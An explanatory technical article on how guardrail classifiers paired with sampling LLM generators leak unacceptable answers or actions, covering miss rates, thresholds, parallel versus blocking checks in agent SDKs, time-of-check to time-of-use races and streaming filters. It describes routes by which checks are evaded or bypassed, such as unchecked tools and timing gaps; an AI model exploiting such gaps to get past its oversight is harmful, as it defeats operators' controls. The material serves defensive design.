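# Whether guardrail checks can be bypassed when a non-deterministic model is paired with a separate classifier

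## How an application with a model and a separate classifier works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same request can produce different text each time. In a product built on such a model, the model acts as a generator, which writes the answer or proposes an action such as a refund. Companies often add a second model call to a separate classifier, which judges the request, the answer or the action. The application then allows or blocks that item based on the result. Vendors usually call this check a guardrail.

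Unacceptable items can get past these checks. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 classifiers on the same set of answers, and the one with the best balance of errors still passed 10.60% of the unsafe answers. The useful questions for anyone who builds or assesses an application are how often this happens, by which route, and what trade-offs preventing it involves. The generator's variability is only part of the problem, because a generator that always gave the same answer to the same request could still give a bad one, and an equally consistent classifier could pass it every time.

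### One question, from the customer to the reply

Suppose a phone company runs a customer-service assistant, and a customer asks why this month's bill is higher than the last one. The application handles the message in four steps:

1. Input check. The application sends the customer's message to the classifier together with a written policy. If the classifier passes it, the request continues.
2. Generation. The application sends the message to the generator, along with its standing instructions and the customer's billing records. The generator writes a draft.
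3. Output check. The application sends the draft to the classifier, which judges it against a policy for answers.
4. Delivery. The customer receives the draft, or a standard apology if the classifier blocked it.

The same order appears in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the manual for a gateway that sits between client programs and models. The gateway sends the classifier the policy as an instruction and the message as separate material to judge. The classifier must return a short structured record with a field named "flagged", and if that field is true, the client program gets an error instead of an answer. One of the manual's sample policies for a support assistant blocks off-topic messages, such as a request for a lasagna recipe, and another blocks requests to compare the product with a competitor's. "Unacceptable" here means whatever the operator's policy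 forbids, whether or not it is dangerous.

A classifier call can also time out or return something the application cannot parse, so a check has three possible outcomes: pass, block and no usable result. Databricks allows up to two attempts of 15 seconds each, then blocks the request, so its checks fail closed. OpenAI documented the opposite default for its guardrails library. A check that fails to execute counts as not triggered, so it fails open unless developers switch on a strict mode that raises an error instead.

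### The same assistant issues a refund

Now the customer writes that the company charged her twice and asks for €40 back. The input check correctly passes the message. The generator can only produce a structured proposal, in effect "call the refund tool with this order number and this amount", which the application's own code carries out. Before doing so, the application can make another classifier call, the tool check.

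Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, documentation from another data-platform company, describes checks on the user's message, the proposed tool call, the data that the tool returns, and the final answer. The check on the tool call gives equal weight to whether the call is within the application's permitted scope and whether its arguments contain dangerous values. The check on returned data exists because a web page or database record can contain text that the generator would follow as an instruction.

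A person can take the classifier's place at this point. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses the example of a support agent that can cancel orders. When the generator proposes a cancellation, the run pauses and records a request for approval. The application approves or rejects the request, immediately or much later, and then resumes the same run. A refund tool could work the same way.

After the refund goes through, the generator writes "I have refunded €40 to your card", and the output check evaluates that sentence. It will probably pass because it is polite and true, as it would be even if the assistant had refunded the wrong order. The application can still withhold the message at this point, but that would not reverse the refund. For that reason, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, and not to rely on input and output checks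 alone.

Judging a refund also takes different information from judging a sentence. A classifier that receives only the tool call might detect an odd amount, but it can't determine whether the company charged the customer twice. It needs the order record and the refund policy to determine whether the customer is owed the money.

### What kind of model does the judging

A guard model is a language model trained further on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta from a 7-billion-parameter model and 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The team wrote separate instructions for judging the user's message and the assistant's answer, because users mostly ask for help and assistants mostly supply it. Later developers used far more data. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes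 models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on over 1.19 million samples.

A small guard model can perform about as well as a much larger one. Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked items that deserved blocking) with recall (the share of unacceptable items that the classifier blocked). *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small model that assigns categories without writing any text. Its F1 scores were competitive with those of models that had 23 to 90 times as many parameters, and it processed 16 times as much text in the same time.

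An application can instead give its policy to a general model and ask for a verdict, as Databricks and Cloudera both do. This makes the policy easy to change. A support team can write a rule about competitors in an afternoon, while a guard model trained on violence and self-harm may have no category for competitors. But each check adds the cost and delay of another call to the general model, and Databricks warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent decisions.

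The remaining option is a hosted moderation service, a classifier that another company runs. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference describes one that returns a score for each category of harm and an overall "flagged" value. The application has to act on these results, and OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or intervening with the account. Developers can also request the scores in the same call that generates an answer, but the service doesn't hold back flagged answers. The model generates as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to review the scores before they show the output or act on it.

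### From a score to a verdict

Many classifiers produce a number before they produce a verdict. Llama Guard begins its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe", and the model gives each of these two tokens a raw value, a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to turn the logits into a score. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe":

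p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If u is 1 and s is 0, the score is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73. The application compares the score with a threshold. It blocks this item at a threshold of 0.5 but passes it at 0.8.

Lowering the classifier's threshold for blocking reduces the miss rate, which is the share of unacceptable items it passes, but raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable items it blocks. Qwen3Guard offers a coarse version of this choice through a third label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. For the 8-billion-parameter model, F1 on user messages from the ToxicChat test set was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis test set, strict mode scored higher, with 91.4 compared to 76.0 in loose mode. Neither setting is right in general, because the two test sets define unsafe content differently.

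Databricks asks its classifier for a confidence value between 0 and 1 but blocks whenever the classifier returns "flagged: true", whatever the confidence, so the effective threshold lies inside the classifier. An application that uses a hosted service can set its own threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation guardrail* shows a threshold of 0.1 on OpenAI's category scores, which blocks text that OpenAI itself would not flag.

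Cloudera's default output check weights harmlessness at 50, instruction-following at 30 and relevance at 20, and blocks anything that scores below a threshold of 70 to 75. The weights must sum to 100, which suggests that the total is a plain weighted average. If so, a draft with half marks for harmlessness and full marks for the rest scores 25 + 30 + 20 = 75 and passes, because the other two scores offset the low harmlessness score. An operator who wants to prevent this would need a separate check for harmlessness.

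Thresholds do not carry over well from one classifier to another. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), two classifiers' scores for ordinary inputs clustered tightly near zero, while scores from Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, were much more spread out. A classifier can also rank items well but have a poor threshold. Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking performance in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but its overall F1 of 82.75 was lower than that of three other models.

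A score of 0.95 also does not necessarily mean that the verdict is right 95 times in 100. Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of nine guard models with their actual accuracy and found an average gap of more than 11 percentage points for each model. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

### Sampling and temperature

The generator uses the same arithmetic over many more options. At each step it assigns a logit to every token that could come next. The software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the conversion. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the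 top candidate, so the same input usually produces the same output, though numerical effects in the serving system can still change it.

The generator computes each token from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens, so one unlikely draw early on can lead to a quite different draft. If two customers ask the same question about a tariff, one may get the correct explanation while the other is offered a discount that does not exist.

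The classifier may also sample its output. An application that compares the earlier example's score of 0.73 with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the item every time the classifier returns that score. If the application instead has the classifier generate its verdict as text at temperature 1, it writes "safe" in about 27% of runs. Wu and colleagues ran their generators at temperature 0.7 to get varied answers, and their classifiers at temperature 0.

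### Where leaks come from

A leak occurs when the application shows an unacceptable answer or carries out an unacceptable action despite having a check against it. This happens when the classifier misclassifies the item, classifies it too late, or does not classify it at all. All three failures happen by accident, but a user can also deliberately try to trigger them.

A classifier can misjudge a request even when the user isn't trying to fool it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests, much as an assistant adds documents that it has looked up. This changed the verdict for about 11% of the requests, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Adding the passages to the context for judging answers changed about 8% of verdicts. Deliberate attacks can do far more damage. The most effective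 attack strategy that Wu and colleagues tried lowered the F1 score of their best classifier for final answers from 86.11 to 35.16.

A classifier can reach the correct verdict too late to prevent an action. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation, input checks run in parallel with the generator by default, so a tool may already have run when the verdict arrives. If the classifier is slow and the payment system is fast, a €40 payment can go through before the check stops it, even when nobody is trying to exploit the delay. A user who notices that actions go through before the refusal appears has a reason to request more of them.

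Some items never reach the classifier, so a more accurate classifier would not catch them. They are also the easiest to overlook, because they leave no verdict in the logs. OpenAI's tool checks cover function tools that the developer defines, but not hosted tools or some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands. Databricks extracts only the text of the latest message, leaving out earlier turns, tool calls and images, and notes that its checks therefore cannot detect a pattern that builds up over several messages. A developer can create such a gap by adding one new tool, and a persistent user can find it by trial and error.

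### How many leaks to expect

If the classifier judges every draft before delivery, only wrong judgements remain, and a single multiplication gives the leak rate, the share of requests that end in a leak:

leak rate = share of unacceptable drafts × miss rate on those drafts

If 2% of the assistant's drafts are unacceptable and the classifier misses 10% of those, the leak rate is 2% × 10% = 0.2%. At 100,000 requests a day, the assistant writes 2,000 unacceptable drafts, the classifier blocks 1,800, and customers see 200. This assumes one draft per request; retries would change these numbers. For drafts the classifier never judges, the miss rate is effectively 100%.

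The false alarm rate applies to the 98,000 acceptable drafts in the same traffic. The classifier that missed 10.60% of unsafe answers in the tests by Wu and colleagues also blocked 14.76% of the safe ones. At that rate, the phone company would refuse more than 14,000 good answers a day. The figure for billing questions is probably much lower, since many of the test requests were harmful, but an operator who lowers the threshold to eliminate the 200 leaks should expect to block more good answers.

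The miss rate in the formula has to be the classifier's miss rate on the unacceptable drafts this generator writes, but benchmark averages come from other material. In the test set of Wu and colleagues, 45% of the final answers were unsafe, and two of the four generators were versions with their refusal behaviour suppressed. The Qwen team took unsafe answers for its training data from models without safety training, because models with that training rarely write them. A phone company's assistant has presumably had safety training, so the bad drafts it still writes are likely to be the less obvious ones, such as a wrong promise in a friendly tone. There is no reason to think a classifier catches those as often as it catches open threats.

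Measurements show that a classifier's performance can vary widely with the model whose answers it checks. Liu and colleagues grouped one set of answers to adversarial requests by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 91.2 on answers from Starling and 60.0 on answers from Llama 2. These scores can't be used in the formula as miss rates, because the subsets were small and F1 also depends on false alarms and the mix of items.

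Subject matter also affects how often a classifier blocks acceptable content. On one set of legal material in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 2 blocked every acceptable item and ShieldGemma blocked none. ShieldGemma's result doesn't by itself show that it can tell acceptable content from unacceptable content, because a classifier that never blocks anything would get the same result.

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of blatant violations and 18% of subtle ones. Its miss rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of each is 10%. If nine in ten of the assistant's unacceptable drafts are subtle, the classifier's miss rate on those unacceptable drafts is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 18% = 16.4%, and the phone company has 328 leaks a day instead of the 200 expected from the benchmark.

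## Deciding whether the model may start before the check has finished

Even a perfect classifier would allow leaks if its verdicts arrived after a tool had run. Developers take this risk to respond faster. An input check delays every request, including harmless ones, and an application can hide the delay by starting the model while the classifier is still running.

### Three arrangements on one timeline

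Suppose the phone company's input check takes 400 milliseconds (ms), and the generator issues a refund call 250 ms after it starts. A customer sends a request that the policy forbids, and the classifier blocks it. The refund can still go through, depending on how the application schedules the check and the generator.

With a blocking check, the generator waits for the verdict. Because the check rejects this request, the generator never starts and never proposes a refund. With a parallel check that holds results, the check and the generator both start at 0 ms. The generator proposes the refund at 250 ms, and the application keeps the proposal in memory until the verdict arrives at 400 ms, then discards it. A parallel check that only cancels has the same timing, but the application carries out the refund call as soon as the generator proposes it. When the verdict arrives, the refund tool has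 been running for 150 ms, and cancelling can stop only the work that remains.

| Arrangement | Generator starts | Tool starts if the verdict is pass | Tool starts if the verdict is block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | 400 ms | 650 ms | never |
| Parallel check that holds results | 0 ms | 400 ms | never |
| Parallel check that only cancels | 0 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms |

Let c be the time the check takes and g the time the generator needs to reach its first tool call. On an acceptable request, the tool starts at c + g under a blocking check, at the later of c and g if the application holds results until the verdict, and at g if it only cancels after a failed check. Holding therefore delays the tool only when g is smaller than c, which is also the only case in which cancelling lets a tool run before the verdict.

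The tool call can come before the verdict on some runs and after it on others, because the timing of both varies. A check that usually takes 200 ms will sometimes take 500, and a generator that samples its output may call the tool immediately on one run and write a paragraph first on another. Suppose 1,000 of the phone company's daily requests are forbidden refund requests, the classifier flags 900 of them, and in 5% of those cases the tool call comes before the verdict. Then 45 refunds start even though the classifier was right, in addition to any from the 100 requests it missed. A test run when traffic is light might not show this problem.

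The delay from a blocking check can be small. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system whose classifier outputs a single token, allow or block, and reuses stored computation so it processes only the new request or answer. At 5 to 50 requests a second, its median time was 19 to 25 ms, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 ms. A check that fast would typically move the refund call from 250 ms to about 275 ms, which few customers would notice.

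### The case of the OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a code library for applications in which a model calls tools. By default, its input checks run in parallel with the model, so they can only cancel a run that has already started. When a check rejects a request, it triggers a "tripwire", which raises an error and halts the run.

*Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), a GitHub request from the month the SDK came out, proposed a code change to make the agent's first step wait for the input check. The developer, rach, objected that an agent with access to a file system could delete files while a check forbidding this was still running. A maintainer closed the request three days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted the check first could run it in their own code before starting the agent.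 When rach asked why it was designed this way, the maintainer cited latency, because if the check passes, the agent has already made progress.

Another user, adeelmc, described a different symptom in version 0.1.0, from June 2025. *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised* reports that the check tripped and the SDK raised the error, but OpenAI's traces showed tools executing afterwards.

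The two reports concern different faults. In the timeline above, the refund at 250 ms goes through because the check hasn't returned a verdict yet, and this would happen however quickly the software cancels the run after a verdict. If the agent made a second tool call at 600 ms, the verdict would have been available for 200 ms, and the call would go through only if the software failed to stop the run.

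OpenAI dealt with the early tool call by adding an option named run_in_parallel to input checks. RVV-karma, a first-time contributor, wrote the code, and OpenAI released it in version 0.6.0 on 18 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2026). If a developer sets the option to false, the check finishes before the agent starts. In a separate documentation change, RVV-karma (2025) gave preventing race conditions as one reason to do so. The default remained parallel, so developers who upgraded without changing the option kept the old behaviour.

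OpenAI released fixes for the late tool call in 2026. Version 0.8.0, released in February, cancels the model's task when a parallel input check trips. Version 0.14.1, released in April, stops streamed runs, which deliver output piece by piece, from executing tools after a "known" tripwire. The April fix doesn't cover the refund at 250 ms, because the tripwire isn't known at that moment.

The current documentation still says that input checks run in parallel by default. OpenAI recommends blocking execution when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high, and parallel execution when lower latency matters more than avoiding work that a failed check would waste. An agent that can pay out money or delete files should use blocking execution, which its developer has to turn on. In the JavaScript version of the library, OpenAI also made runs without streaming wait for parallel input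 checks before completing a turn. The JavaScript guide still warns that tools may already have run, so developers shouldn't rely on that wait unless they have tested it in the version they use.

Blocking mode also depends on the application reading the classifier's verdict correctly. One example in OpenAI's JavaScript guide is meant to stop customers from getting help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so the guardrail trips when the classifier finds that a message is *not* homework.

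Other frameworks have similar arrangements. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a post on the LangChain forum, a developer called gui asked how to stop an agent in LangGraph, LangChain's agent library, as soon as a parallel check fails. The answer was to raise an error in the check, which makes LangGraph cancel whatever is still running. DEENUU1 (2026) proposed the opposite default for another framework, with the input check running before each request to the model. Developers could instead choose a parallel mode that cancels the model call when the check trips.

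### Running in parallel but holding the response

Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, offers the middle arrangement from the table. Its guardrail system sits between a customer's agents and the models they call. In the system's "during-call" mode, the check on the user's input runs alongside the model, and the system holds the response until both have finished. If the check finds a violation, the agent gets an error instead of the response.

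This protects tools as well as text, provided the agent's own code runs the tool calls. A proposed refund is part of the model's response, and the agent can't act on a response it hasn't received. With the numbers from the timeline, the agent receives the proposal at 400 ms if the check passes, and doesn't receive it at all if the check blocks it.

Holding the model's answer until the check finishes wastes work on blocked requests, because the application discards whatever the model has already done. Writer notes that its blocking mode is faster when it blocks a request, because it never calls the model. The wasted calls are probably a small expense for an application that blocks one request in a hundred, but they may not be for one under constant abuse. The check that runs during the call covers only the input, so catching a bad answer to a harmless question requires an output check. Displaying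 the answer before the output check finishes raises its own timing problems.

### Why cancelling cannot undo a refund

Cancelling stops work inside the application, but it can't recall an email or a refund request already sent to a payment company's server. For the refund, the application can only stop waiting for the reply. The database can roll back a write completely until the application commits it. After that, a second write can restore the old value, but other programs may already have read the new one and acted on it.

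Cancelling may not stop even a tool that runs on the application's own machine. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that the Python SDK has run ordinary synchronous tools on separate worker threads since version 0.8.0. Python can stop waiting for a thread but can't force it to end, so a refund function that has started will probably finish even after the SDK cancels the rest of the run. In earlier versions, these tools ran on the same thread as the rest of the agent, so a slow tool could delay the handling of the verdict.

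After a cancellation, it may be unclear whether the refund went through, and an agent that assumes it failed and retries may pay the customer twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) scores an agent's actual result separately from what the agent can certify, because a task can be complete without the evidence to prove it.

The remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the first, such as charging the €40 back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, notes that payments, messages and deletions often can't be literally undone, because the agent doesn't own the systems they changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. Compensation also comes too late for some effects. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), which describes software for managing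 agents' tool calls, an agent can cancel a booking afterwards, but it can't undo the recipient having read an email.

Some work can still start before the verdict. To make agents faster, engineers have closely studied running tool calls before the agent asks for them. According to *TomasuLLM* (2026), earlier such systems could safely keep early results only if the calls had no side effects. TomasuLLM runs the predicted calls in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and hides their results until the main agent has chosen the action and a validation step has accepted the result. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can revert changes to files and processes, and excludes any effect that the sandboxes cannot isolate.

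These systems predict what the agent will do next, while an application that runs its check in parallel predicts that the verdict will be "pass", but the same distinction applies to both. The phone company's assistant can look up a bill at 250 ms and discard the result at 400 ms if the check fails, but it should not send a refund before the check has finished. Lookups need care too, because searching an outside website sends the search terms to another company, and the application can't get them back.

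### Checking the action before it runs

A blocking input check prevents the early refund, but the generator may still select the wrong order after an acceptable message. The tool check is meant to catch that error, and it is useless unless it also blocks.

In the Agents SDK, a tool check runs every time the agent uses that tool. It can let the call proceed, skip it and send the generator a message instead, or stop the run with an error. In OpenAI's separate guardrails library, the check for injected instructions runs before and after each tool call. By default, it rejects the offending call and lets the agent continue so it can explain the problem to the user, but developers can choose to halt the run instead. Continuing is friendlier to a customer who mistyped an order number, but it also gives the generator another chance to propose something unacceptable.

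Checking tool calls takes longer than checking a single input because an agent may call many tools. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports timings from 50 test cases with 277 tool-use steps. The agent itself took 3.75 seconds per step. Safety Sentry, a classifier that returns execute, ask or refuse with a reason, added 1.57 seconds per step, and Llama Guard 3, which returned only a verdict, added 0.15. At an average of 5.5 steps per case, Safety Sentry added almost 9 seconds and Llama Guard less than 1, compared with about 21 seconds for the agent itself. An application can reduce the added time by checking only the tools that change something.

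The "ask" verdict passes the decision to a person. OpenAI added approval pauses to the Python SDK in version 0.8.0. In its advice on security work, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action with only the context needed to judge it, and blocking the action if the review times out. A person reviewing every €5 credit would be slow and would soon stop paying attention, so approval suits large or unusual actions best.

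If an action can be split into two steps, the application can do most of the work before the verdict arrives, then commit or discard what it has prepared. An email can wait as a draft, and many card systems can reserve an amount first and collect it later. In the timeline, the assistant could fill in the refund form at 250 ms and submit it at 400 ms, after the check passes. The preparation must itself be harmless, though, and a card reservation may not be, because the customer can see it and may be unable to spend the reserved amount.

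*Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to whole groups of tool calls, which it treats as one transaction. It states the condition for committing as a formula:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the transaction, C combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy, E is the effects on outside systems, and W and D are the local state that the software can restore. The transaction may commit only if it is valid under C, all its outside effects are still on hold, and the local state has a restore point. If the check fails, Cordon restores the local state and never releases the outside effects. Once an outside effect has been released, Cordon can provide only a record of what happened and, where possible, compensation.

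### When the checked item changes before its use

All these remedies make the action wait for the verdict, which creates another risk because what the classifier judged may change in the meantime. Suppose the billing department corrects the double charge in the morning, and after lunch a reviewer approves the €40 refund using an order record that doesn't show the correction. The verdict was reasonable given that record, but the customer gets the money twice. Security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can happen by accident, as here, or because someone deliberately changes a file or web page after the check.

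Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this problem in agents built on language models. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and removed those designed to test injected instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls. They searched the remaining 66 by hand for an early call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed, and found this pattern in 56. The opportunity is therefore common in ordinary work, but this count doesn't measure how often anything actually changes between the two calls.

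They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor, which looked for risky pairs of tools, detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It knew only the tools' descriptions and not the user's request, which the authors give as the reason for the poor result.
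- Fusing two calls into a single operation shortened the gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds when they used all three defences together.

The combination reduced the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. If those percentages refer to all 66 tasks, that is a drop from eight tasks to five, which is too small a difference to rely on. The shorter gap is the more useful result. If a record changes at random moments, about one twentieth as many changes will fall within a gap of 0.08 seconds as within one of 1.77 seconds. But a fused operation also leaves no point between the two calls for a classifier to intervene. Fusing tools also cannot close the gap created when an approval waits an hour for a reviewer, which is about 2,000 times as long as 1.77 seconds.

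The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on this problem. The second reports the same race in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

### Tying the verdict to what the application executes

The most direct remedy is to make a verdict valid only for the exact content that the classifier or reviewer saw. For the refund, this could work as follows:

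1. The application writes down the proposal as fixed data: the order number, recipient, amount and version number of the order record.
2. It computes a digest of these data, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of them changes, and submits the same data for judgement.
3. It stores the verdict together with the digest.
4. Just before payment, it computes the digest again from the outgoing request and the current version number. If the digests differ, the old verdict no longer counts and the proposal needs a new one.
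5. It marks the verdict as used, so that the same approval can't release a second refund.

The application can keep the copy of a file that it checked and use that. It can do the same for a web page by giving the generator the stored text instead of fetching the page again.

The generator's randomness is another reason to do this. If the application gets an approval and then resends the original request, the generator samples again and may propose €400. The Agents SDK avoids this by storing the paused run, with its pending tool call, and resuming from there. A developer who builds an approval step by hand can easily make the mistake of resending the request.

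*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a version for agents that work in a web browser. When the user approves a payment, the system records the recipient and the amount, then compares them with the request the browser is about to send. This comparison works regardless of how or when the page changed. In the paper's tests, an approval prompt without it failed completely against changes made after the click.

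The software has to check that the parts of an approval all come from the same approval, as well as checking each part separately. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) binds an approval to the target, the operation, the version and a digest of the content. In its example, someone approves an action at version 7 and again at version 8. If the software only checks the parts one by one, a bundle that mixes parts of both approvals can pass, because each part is genuine.

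A small gap remains between the last comparison and the action. If one system holds the approval and performs the write, it can check the approval and write in a single uninterruptible step. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a prototype that checks the current permissions again at the point of action and uses up each permit before the effect occurs. It does this within one program's memory, however, and the paper acknowledges that real providers have their own rules for simultaneous requests and partial failures. The phone company can't update its own database and a payment company's server in one uninterruptible step, but it can attach a unique number to each refund request so that, if the payment company supports this, a repeated number won't cause a second payment.

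## Checking an answer while it is being shown

An application can delay a refund by 150 ms while the classifier checks it, and the customer won't notice. A written answer is harder to hold back because most chat applications stream their answers, displaying the text piece by piece as the generator writes it. The classifier can't judge the whole answer until the generator has finished it, and by then the application may have displayed all of it.

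Suppose the phone company's assistant explains the higher bill in 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. At 50 tokens a second, the generator takes 3.2 seconds. The first word appears almost immediately, but a classifier that takes 36 ms finishes checking the full text after about 3.24 seconds. A faster classifier would hardly help, since generation takes almost all of that time.

Streaming can therefore raise the leak rate even if the classifier stays the same. The earlier estimate of 200 leaks a day assumed that the application checked each draft before delivery. If it displays the text first, customers may also see some or all of the 1,800 unacceptable drafts that the classifier correctly flagged.

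### Four designs

1. Hold the full answer. The application collects the whole draft, sends it to the classifier, and displays it only after a pass. The customer looks at an empty screen in the meantime.
2. Release checked chunks. The application collects a sentence or a fixed number of characters in a buffer, has the classifier judge it, and displays it after a pass. It repeats this until the answer ends or a chunk fails.
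3. Release at once and check behind. The application displays each token as it arrives and sends the text to the classifier in parallel. If the classifier finds a violation, the application stops the stream and can try to remove what it has already displayed.
4. Judge each prefix and predict where it leads. A prefix is the answer so far. The classifier estimates how likely the answer is to become unacceptable, so that the application can stop before the unacceptable part exists.

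The fourth design changes what the classifier predicts, so an application can combine it with either the second or the third.

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, from the manual for its guardrails library, describes the first and third designs. By default, all checks finish before the application shows any output. With streaming on, the input checks still run first, but the output checks run alongside the stream, and OpenAI warns that violating content may briefly appear. F5, which sells network and security software, uses the first design in its AI gateway even when the client program requests a stream. The gateway collects the full response and returns it in one piece.

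### What Microsoft and Amazon document

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, it buffers a chunk of text, runs its filters on it, and returns it if it passes. Customers can switch to an "Asynchronous Filter", which returns every token immediately and runs the filters while the answer streams. If they detect a violation, the service sends an error and ends the stream. Microsoft guarantees that this error comes within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. An earlier page, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, gives the same figure, but the mode was then a preview for approved customers and is now open to all.

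English text has about four characters per token, so 1,000 characters are about 250 tokens. A generator that writes 50 tokens a second produces them in 5 seconds. Someone who reads four words a second gets through about 20 words in that time, which is enough for a wrong promise or another customer's address. These figures assume typical text and readers, and any delay before the application removes the text adds to the reading time. A generator four times as fast would take 1.25 seconds, but it would still put 1,000 characters on the screen.

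The bill explanation is only about 640 characters long, so it fits inside the window. Microsoft could keep its guarantee and still send the signal after the customer has received the last word. The filters may usually be faster, but a developer can rely only on the limit. The guarantee also covers only the timing of signals for violations the filters detect, so it doesn't reduce the miss rate.

In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words arrive token by token without any check. A notice then clears characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt, for four categories of harm, including violence. Only the next message flags protected material in the same range and ends the stream.

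Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that in the default synchronous mode, Bedrock buffers one or more chunks and applies the customer's policies before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks as soon as they are available, and they may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes. If the scan finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists both modes as valid settings for Bedrock's conversation interface.

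Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces a detail such as a phone number with a placeholder and delivers the rest of the answer. This presumably works only on text that Bedrock hasn't sent yet. Losing masking may be the bigger loss for a phone company, because most answers that contain an account number are otherwise fine, and without masking the company can only block them or let the number through.

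Both companies make the safer mode the default, but developers may leave it to make text stream more smoothly. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a code library, addresses the complaint that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. The chunks appear because the filter holds text back until it has been checked. The page gives a fix that some users reported, which is to switch the filter to asynchronous. A developer who does this also stops the service from checking text before customers see it.

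Microsoft recommends its default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. The phone company's assistant belongs in the first group.

### The delay that each design adds

Releasing an answer in checked chunks can add very little time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that judges an answer sentence by sentence. The paper gives formulas for the total time until the customer has the full answer, where N is the number of tokens in the answer, M is the number of chunks, D is the time for one check, and v is the generator's speed in tokens per second.

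Check at the end: T = N/v + D

Check each chunk while the generator waits: T = N/v + M × D

Check each chunk while the generator continues: T = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

In the last formula, (N/M)/v is the time the generator takes to write one chunk. If a check takes less time than that, it finishes while the generator is still writing the next chunk, so Δ is zero and the check adds no delay. Only the check on the final chunk always adds time, because no text is left to generate while it runs.

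Yu and colleagues measured answers averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, and checks averaging 36 ms each. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, generating an answer takes 160/50 = 3.2 seconds. A single check at the end raises the total to 3.24 seconds. If the generator pauses for each of 16 checks, they add 16 × 0.036 = 0.58 seconds, and the total is 3.78 seconds. If the generator keeps running during the checks, the total is again 3.24 seconds, because each ten-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds to generate, so every check except the last finishes before the next chunk is ready.

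The first and last arrangements have equal totals, but the customer experiences them differently. With overlapping checks, the customer sees the first chunk after 0.2 + 0.036 ≈ 0.24 seconds.

| Design | First text appears | Answer complete | Customer can see unchecked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the full answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | no |
| Checked chunks, generator waits | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | no |
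| Checked chunks, generator continues | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | no |
| Release at once, check behind | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | yes |

On these figures, releasing unchecked text makes the answer start about a fifth of a second sooner and finish at almost the same time. An application with a fast classifier therefore has little reason to do it.

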